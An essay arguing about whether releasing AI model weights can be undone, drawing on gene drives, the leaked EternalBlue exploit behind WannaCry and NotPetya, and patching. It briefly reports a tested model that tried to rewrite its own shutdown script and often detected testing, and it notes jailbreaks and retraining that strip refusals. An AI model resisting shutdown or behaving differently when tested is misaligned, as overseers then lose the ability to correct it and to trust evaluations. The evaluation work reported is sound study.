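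On 14 October 2025, the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. The policy calls for case-by-case decisions, and IUCN (2025) says that it neither supports nor opposes the technology. The next day, the congress narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, according to IISD's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports a margin of one vote.

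The moratorium's supporters warned that gene drives spread with "no way to reverse or recall them". A revised text, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), mainly targeted modified organisms that can replicate in nature. That was a sensible line, but it separates the limited persistence of the Burkina Faso mosquitoes from the unlimited spread of a gene drive only if members also ask how far each organism can replicate. The case-by-case policy lets them ask this. Neither vote could bind a government.

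In June 2026, researchers at a conference in Tanzania called gene-drive mosquitoes a promising tool against malaria, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

### How model weights differ from organisms

Model weights do not reproduce by themselves. Someone has to copy the file, and running the model takes a computer and electricity. A model would stop spreading if everybody lost interest in it, whereas toads keep breeding regardless of human interest. The gene drive equation therefore can't predict how widely a model will spread. An AI agent that copied its own weights to other machines would weaken this difference.

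AI models spread because people copy them, so authorities can at least put pressure on the sites and companies that pass them on, an option they don't have with mosquitoes. But people can also send a file past any perimeter in minutes, and some will want to. In this respect, the spread of a model is more like New Zealand's farmers spreading a virus than like the virus spreading on its own.

Living things also meet biological resistance as they spread. Some rabbits became immune to the virus, and mutations can block a gene drive. A downloaded model has no natural enemies and keeps working as it did on the day of its release, so any adaptation has to come from the people and systems it might harm.

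Newer models can displace older ones, as Chinese models have largely displaced Meta's, and this limits the harm from any single release. No competitor has displaced the cane toad, but a newer strain did displace the rabbit virus. *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* describes this strain, which emerged in Europe in 2010 and outcompeted the older one, partly because it can infect rabbits that are immune to its predecessor. The new strain is in one way worse because it also infects hares, and a more capable model could likewise be worse than the one it displaces. Unlike the old strain, which needs live rabbits to survive, an old model lasts as long as one person keeps the file.

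## Leaked cyberweapons and the repair of their targets

Leaked hacking tools resemble model weights more closely than toads or mosquitoes do, because they are files that people copy. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody could take the tools back, so defenders had to repair the computers they attacked. The repair worked wherever someone installed it. Within eleven weeks of the leak, two of the most expensive cyberattacks in history had got in through computers that lacked it.

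### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want. EternalBlue, the best known of the leaked exploits, used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It let an attacker take over a computer without anyone clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the exploit had been stolen.

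On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploits. Two days later, the US government encouraged everyone to install it (CISA, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability*, 2017). The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, so defenders had a month to apply the patch first.

On 12 May someone used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and then searched for more computers to infect. It affected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's National Audit Office. Estimates of the losses run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The United States later blamed North Korea.

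NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers, whom the US and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not bring the files back. Microsoft counted about 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. NotPetya reached far fewer machines than WannaCry but did about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate, because it destroyed the networks of large companies. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million.

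NotPetya could also infect repaired computers, because it collected passwords from each machine it infected and used them to log in to others. One unrepaired computer could therefore expose a whole company. A defective airbag in one car, by contrast, does not endanger a driver whose own airbag has been replaced.

### Why a two-month-old repair left so many exposed

WannaCry's best-documented victim is England's National Health Service (NHS). The attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 GP practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of more than 19,000. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere.

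Most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but their owners hadn't installed the update that protected against it. Only a minority ran the much older Windows XP, though people often blame obsolete computers for the infections. Trusts could also have kept WannaCry out by changing their firewall settings, even without the update.

NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent out critical alerts in March and April, but nobody had a formal way to check whether trusts had acted on them. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. It could not order them to improve, just as the American car regulator cannot make owners get their cars repaired.

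A hospital may put off an update because installing it can mean restarting equipment that staff are using, and can break other software. This disruption is certain and immediate, whereas the attack may never come. A repair works only once it is installed, so supporters of repair as an answer to leaks need to account for this delay.

### What the stop domain did

Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. On the evening of 12 May, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for about $10 in order to study the program. After that, WannaCry did not lock newly infected computers that could reach the address.

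The National Audit Office credits the registration of the address with preventing more disruption in the NHS. But it did not unlock files, remove WannaCry from infected machines or fix the flaw in Windows. It also didn't help computers that couldn't reach the address, for example because their network blocked outside connections. Within days, researchers found altered versions of WannaCry without the check. Anyone with a copy of a program can remove its off switch, just as anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals.

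Between 15 May and mid-September, the NHS found 92 more organisations whose computers were contacting the address. Some may have been contacting it as part of their own security work. The rest had presumably caught WannaCry after Hutchins disarmed it, and so were still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

The EternalBlue exploit stayed in use for years. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue. In spring 2019 the security company ESET was recording hundreds of thousands of attempted EternalBlue attacks a day, though some of these came from companies testing their own networks. Almost a million computers still exposed the outdated file-sharing system to the internet, more than two years after Microsoft's repair.

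### Deciding before control is lost

The NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US government agencies decide whether to report a newly discovered software flaw to its maker or keep it secret for spying, police work or military use. An earlier version of the process existed for much of the time the NSA reportedly held EternalBlue.

The White House published the rules on 15 November 2017, after the leak had embarrassed it. The Washington Times (2017) notes that this was the first time the public could see which agencies take part and what they consider. The charter groups the considerations under four headings:

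- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find or acquire the flaw, and how many systems would still lack a repair a year after its release
- **Intelligence and operations:** how useful the flaw is for spying, law enforcement or war, and whether another method would do
- **Commerce:** what would happen to relations with industry if people learned that the government had known
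- **International relations:** how disclosure or secrecy would affect allies

If the agencies can't agree, they vote. Each year they review any flaw they have kept secret. Under the charter, the agencies presume that disclosure is usually in the national interest, and FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" as a result.

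Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes, however, that the NSA, which has much to gain from keeping flaws secret, runs the process's secretariat. The charter also exempts flaws that the government has promised a supplier or foreign partner to keep secret, so an agency can buy an exploit on terms that avoid the review. *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), from the Open Technology Institute, an American reform group, welcomed the charter's publication but called the process "highly secretive". The process has become only slightly more open since then. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years, but the official figures left out how many it was still keeping.

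Through the process, the government considers the right question while it can still choose. Once a tool has leaked, the only choice left is how quickly to repair the targets. An AI developer deciding whether to publish weights could borrow several of the charter's questions, particularly the one about how many systems would remain unrepaired a year later. The answer would be more useful if people who do not profit from the release helped to give it.

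### The tools that leaked in 2025

Governments have continued to lose control of such tools. In February 2026 an American court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The contractor had built the components only for the US government and selected allies. The broker advertises that its customers include the Russian government.

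A week later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described an iPhone hacking kit that combined 23 exploits. Google first caught parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer a suspected Russian spying group planted it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency, targeting anyone who visited on an old iPhone.

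Two former employees of the American contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division had built at least part of Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit (Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*). Schneier, a security expert, thinks an employee of that division sold the kit to Russia, but this is his inference, and Google considers it unclear how the kit spread.

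Apple had already repaired all the flaws by the time Google saw anyone use the Coruna kit, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Coruna does not work on an up-to-date iPhone, and it stops running on phones in Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting. Some older phones can't run the current system, and Apple released further repairs for those only after the kit had become public, as iTnews' *Apple patches 'Coruna' exploit* reports. Their owners were exposed the longest and were least able to protect themselves.

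### Repairing software before AI attacks it

Defenders can repair a system only if they know its weak points, can fix them and can get the fixes installed before an attacker arrives. AI is already making weak points much easier to find. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the possible flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, which thousands of other products reuse. The count had reached 37,966 by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed that 94% were real.

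Fixing them is much slower:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The repaired share doubled, but the backlog tripled. The share probably understates progress on the dangerous flaws, because many reports are recent, some are false alarms, and, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), staff consider severity when they approach maintainers. However, a flaw counts as repaired once the maintainer publishes a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it, so the EternalBlue flaw would count as repaired two months before WannaCry.

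Another approach is to prove in advance that software doesn't have certain flaws. An ordinary test tries many inputs and reports any that make the program fail, while formal verification proves mathematically that no input within a stated limit can make it fail. This used to take too much work for most software, since experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core.

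In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. That is far more than people could read, but they don't have to, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing the AI's reasoning looks, so the AI has to try again.

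EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of one kind of chip and operating system. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory. Eliminating memory errors is important because EternalBlue relied on one. But attackers can also exploit a program without crashing it. One critical flaw on Anthropic's list let them bypass the login of the messaging program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator rights.

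Someone therefore still has to specify what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think this has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technique, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. The work is still good evidence that AI can speed up defence, if the improved libraries reach the machines that use them.

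Giving defenders time to make repairs is a reason to delay a release even when the developer has nothing more to learn about its model. In the invented example from the section on proof, waiting one period and learning nothing was worth 1, against 3 for publishing at once. If defenders used that period to cut the possible harm from 60 to 30, waiting would be worth 4. Waiting is better than publishing at once whenever the repairs remove more than a third of the harm, assuming that defenders could not have made them in time after an immediate release. An adaptation buffer is valuable only if people use it to make such repairs.

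### Harms that nobody can patch

Repair is a much weaker substitute for recall when an attacker's target is a person:

| Use of a published model | Can defenders list the weak points? | Can they fix them? | How soon does a fix reach the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking maintained software | Increasingly | Usually | Days to months |
| Attacking devices that no longer get updates | Often | Rarely | When someone replaces the device |
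| Creating a dangerous pathogen | Partly | Sometimes, with vaccines or treatments | Months at best |
| Fraud and manipulation | No | Partly, through warnings and checks on payments | Slowly, and not for everyone |
| Faking sexual images | No | No, though websites can remove them | After the harm |

Biological repair is slow even when it goes well, as Covid-19 showed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. The vaccine needed testing on people, so US regulators authorised it only eleven months later, and manufacturers then had to make enough for everyone. By contrast, a software company can send an update to a billion devices overnight and correct it the following week if something breaks.

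No equivalent of a software update can stop people from believing a convincing lie. Warnings help people recognise a known scam, but a scammer with a capable model can write a new one. Defenders of open release point to outside checks on payments and DNA orders. These checks still help, but they don't make the victim any less vulnerable to an attacker who gets around them.

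## When learning from deployment makes sense if the release is permanent

People can use what they learn from a released AI model to correct the copies already in use, make a better decision about the next model, or prepare the people and systems that the model might harm. OpenAI corrected the copies in use when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. It used what it learned from each size of GPT-2 to decide whether to publish a larger one. Preparation also works for leaked tools. Nobody could take EternalBlue back, but owners of Windows computers could still install Microsoft's patch.

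A permanent release only prevents the developer from correcting copies that are already out. People can still learn a good deal from it, so the harder question is how much harm comes with those lessons and whether the developer could have learned them with less.

### The cost of a mistake that nobody can undo

A rough formula for the harm from a faulty release is:

total harm = h × (D + (1 − r) × L)

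Here h is the harm per day, and D is the number of days before the developer withdraws the model. The share of copies that the withdrawal recovers is r, and L is the number of days that the remaining copies stay in use afterwards. The table uses invented numbers, with h = 1, D = 30 and L = 700:

| Share of copies recovered (r) | Roughly like | Total harm | Total if withdrawal takes 15 days | Harm saved |
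|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hosted model | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 0.75 | A fairly good car recall | 205 | 190 | 7% |
| 0 | Published weights | 730 | 715 | 2% |

Halving the time to withdrawal reduces total harm by 15 in every row, but that is a large share of the total only for the hosted model. The host of a model therefore has good reason to spend money on noticing faults and deciding quickly. A developer that publishes weights gains almost nothing from a fast withdrawal and does better to reduce the daily harm, h. Repairing enough of the software that attackers target to halve h from the start would reduce the total by 365.

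On these numbers, trial and error suits hosted models because one faulty release of weights does as much harm as 24 faulty hosted releases.

The formula is crude. People can keep using copies of published weights after a withdrawal, so r for those weights should be the share of harmful use that the withdrawal ends. The formula also assumes that daily harm is constant. If better tools doubled it halfway through the 730 days, the total harm from the open release would be 1,095 instead of 730.

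### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the pollution, but so much else depended on cars that changing them had become very hard.

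Collingridge thought that better prediction would not solve this. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value expresses a similar preference in economic terms. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge also wanted societies to avoid decisions that they could not take in small steps.

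A developer that hosts a model can watch people use it for months and still change it, though changing it gets harder as customers build products on it and users grow attached to it, as they did to GPT-4o. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the easy means of control on release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

Croy's main objection is that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If mistakes are rare or trivial, the money is wasted. Croy would therefore settle for keeping some correctable options among the alternatives, instead of requiring every technology to be correctable.

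The objection is reasonable for weak models. Hosting a small translation model for a year would reduce its users' privacy and independence and would probably prevent very little harm. Customers of hosted models can also lose a lot when a provider uses its power to correct a model, as they did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. But Croy was writing about computers in education, where a school that regrets one program can switch to another. A hosted alternative protects a model's users in the same way, but it doesn't protect the victim of a criminal who prefers the published model.

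Collingridge also offered a way to learn without taking the risk. Genus and Stirling explain that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may come from similar past decisions, even when nobody has experience with the new technology itself. AI developers have plenty of such cases. For example, they don't need to publish another model to find out whether deleted weights come back, since those of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 already have.

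### Conditions for a responsible experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, treats the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects will appear only in use. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, sets out 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly, adapted from the ethics of medical research. Some of them draw on Collingridge and on Wildavsky's idea of resilience. The eight below separate hosted from open release most clearly, or show a weakness that they share:

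| Condition | Hosting a model | Publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Laboratory tests should come first | Laboratory tests and a hosted period should come first |
| Someone monitors the effects | The host can see how people use the model, which raises privacy concerns | The developer sees only indirect signs |
| Someone can change or stop the experiment | Yes | Only by changing later models |
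| The experiment grows gradually | The host can admit more users in steps | The developer can start with a smaller model |
| People avoid getting locked in | Customers may come to depend on one supplier | Users can keep, adapt or replace the model, though nobody can withdraw it |
| Society stays able to cope with surprises | One failure can affect every customer | Defenders get tools that they control, and so do attackers |
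| A democratically legitimate body approves | Usually the company decides | Usually the company decides |
| Harm is reversible, or someone compensates the victims | The host may be able to identify who caused the harm | Often nobody can |

Hosting does much better than releasing open weights on monitoring and stopping, while open weights do better on dependence and perhaps on resilience. Both do badly on approval, because AI companies mostly release models without approval from a democratically legitimate body. Van de Poel favors that kind of approval over asking every affected person for consent, as a medical trial would, because requiring everyone's consent could let one person block a technology that benefits everybody else.

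Van de Poel treats each condition on the list as a duty that a strong enough moral reason can override, so a developer that cannot stop an experiment is not automatically forbidden to start it. But the condition about other ways of learning is hard to override when learning is the reason for the release. In the invented example, a developer that discovers a fault while hosting a model incurs a loss of 30, and one that discovers the same fault after publishing the weights incurs a loss of 730.

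A developer may still have good reasons to publish, such as giving users privacy or ending their dependence on one company, and it should defend the release on those grounds. Learning from deployment can support the decision only if the developer could not learn the same things by hosting the model.

### What hosted use can show about published weights

Hosted use reveals faults that tests miss and shows the host what people try to misuse a model for. Tse and colleagues warn that the strongest models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

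Evidence of harm from a hosted model applies to published weights more reliably than evidence of good behavior. If the hosted model causes harm despite its safeguards, a downloaded copy will usually do so too, unless the fault came from the host's filters or standing instructions. If the hosted model behaves well, the developer learns much less, because the safeguards may be the reason. Tse and colleagues therefore treat abuse of hosted services as only an indirect sign of what people do with downloaded models.

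Concordia AI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the model that tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek's payment did not depend on the results. 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*, reports that jailbreak attacks adapted to the model cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

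The model had weaker dangerous abilities than the strongest models in all five areas Concordia tested, but Concordia warned that weaker abilities do not mean lower risk in use. It also found that the model often detected that it was being tested, so the results need some caution.

Even the unfiltered tests did not cover everything an attacker can do. Concordia used the model through an API, as a customer would, so it could not alter the weights directly. DeepSeek's own policy requires tests without the hosted service's safeguards, but those tests also fall short if nobody retrains the model. Wallace and colleagues call it a "key flaw" to judge an open model only in the version its developer releases.

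A developer could close part of this gap by letting outsiders retrain the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues suggest offering this service before publishing the model. The developer normally wouldn't restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. It could watch people try to remove the model's refusals or add dangerous skills, and then shut the service down.

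The rehearsal has risks and limits. Some users would get real help with crimes while it lasted, and careful criminals would stay away. Retraining is also only one way to alter a model, since people with the weights can merge it with other models or edit the weights directly. For a model with dangerous skills, admitting only vetted testers would be safer, but the developer would then see only those testers' ideas.

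Z.ai took this kind of approach with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report that vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, including through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order made sense because Z.ai could still act on a bad result at any step before it published the weights.

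### What only publication teaches

Developers can learn some things only by releasing a model's weights, such as how many people will adapt it to a neglected language or whether its built-in protections will survive years of attempts to remove them. Publishing a model also lets any researcher study the numbers inside it, which some research on how models work requires. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same public tools that criminals would use.

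Researchers can do much of this work on models that are already public, and some of it without access to any weights. Casper and colleagues note that several studies showing how retraining weakens safeguards used hosted retraining services. The research case for publishing a new model is therefore strongest when researchers need that particular model, perhaps because its abilities are new, but such models are often the riskiest to publish.

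Publishing a model also makes it harder to learn from deployment, because the developer loses sight of how people use the model just as they start using it most freely. Outsiders can examine the modified versions that people upload and share incident reports, but they can't see copies that nobody uploads. Tse and colleagues think these methods can reveal kinds of misuse but can't close the gap in visibility.

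Attackers also learn from published models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because nobody monitors their experiments. Publishing a model could therefore make hosted models less safe, including other companies'.

### When the loss is limited

Learning from a permanent release makes sense only if people could tolerate the worst likely mistake. The developer has to estimate the daily harm from the most dangerous version of the model that others could make, and assume that harm will continue for years.

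Supporters of proof before release and advocates of release in steps both accept this condition without reservation. DeepSeek's red lines are an attempt to set such a limit. Supporters of iterative deployment accept the condition when they publish weights, as OpenAI did when it tested the most harmful version of gpt-oss it could make. Wallace and colleagues explain that they put extra emphasis on the harm the model would add because nobody could intervene effectively after its release.

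Defenders of open release usually want to limit only the harm that a model adds to what is already possible without it. They and the people who want proof disagree more about who must show that a model is within the limit than about whether a limit is needed.

### When lessons arrive in time

Learning from a released model helps the next one only if the developer finds the fault before releasing it. Suppose a developer publishes weights every 100 days and a fault takes 250 days to discover. The models from day 0, day 100 and day 200 will all have the fault, and in the invented example they will together do 2,190 units of harm. Even in a controlled trial, Vioxx's effect on the heart took 18 months to appear. An AI fault that subtle could easily persist through several generations of models.

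Other developers shorten the time further. Open models trail closed ones by only months, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that the gap had narrowed. A company that waits to learn from its last release makes a better decision about its own model, but a rival may expose the public to much the same danger in the meantime.

Supporters of iterative deployment depend on this condition most, because they accept a fault in the current model mainly on the grounds that they can correct the next one. Advocates of staged release accept the condition and enforce it by requiring a new approval at each step. People who want proof accept it too, but would rather learn before the first permanent release than between the first and the second.

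Defenders of open release mostly don't require that a release be reversible. They expect many people to learn from a published model at once. That approach is reasonable if newer models replace the faulty one, but not if the old model is still good enough for a criminal to use.

### When defences can catch up

Preparing society lowers the daily harm, which is the only way to make an old model less dangerous. How much it helps depends heavily on timing. In the invented example, halving the daily harm from the first day prevents half of the total harm, but if the defences take a year to build, they prevent only a quarter.

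For Tse and colleagues, the decision to release a model includes comparing the danger it creates with a society's ability to absorb that danger, so a model may be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable elsewhere. Open models can help defenders prepare, but Tse and colleagues say this lowers overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers' abilities.

Advocates of open release accept this condition most readily, and for software they have a good argument. Supporters of iterative deployment also accept it, because they favour early release partly to give people time to adapt. Advocates of staged release would give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Those who want proof would count only defences already in place. That seems right for a permanent release, because repairs lag far behind the discovery of software flaws.

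A developer that has held a model back can therefore have a good reason to publish it later, even if the model has not changed. The weights are less dangerous if hospitals have repaired their systems in the meantime, but the release of stronger models by rivals does not alone make the hospitals any safer.
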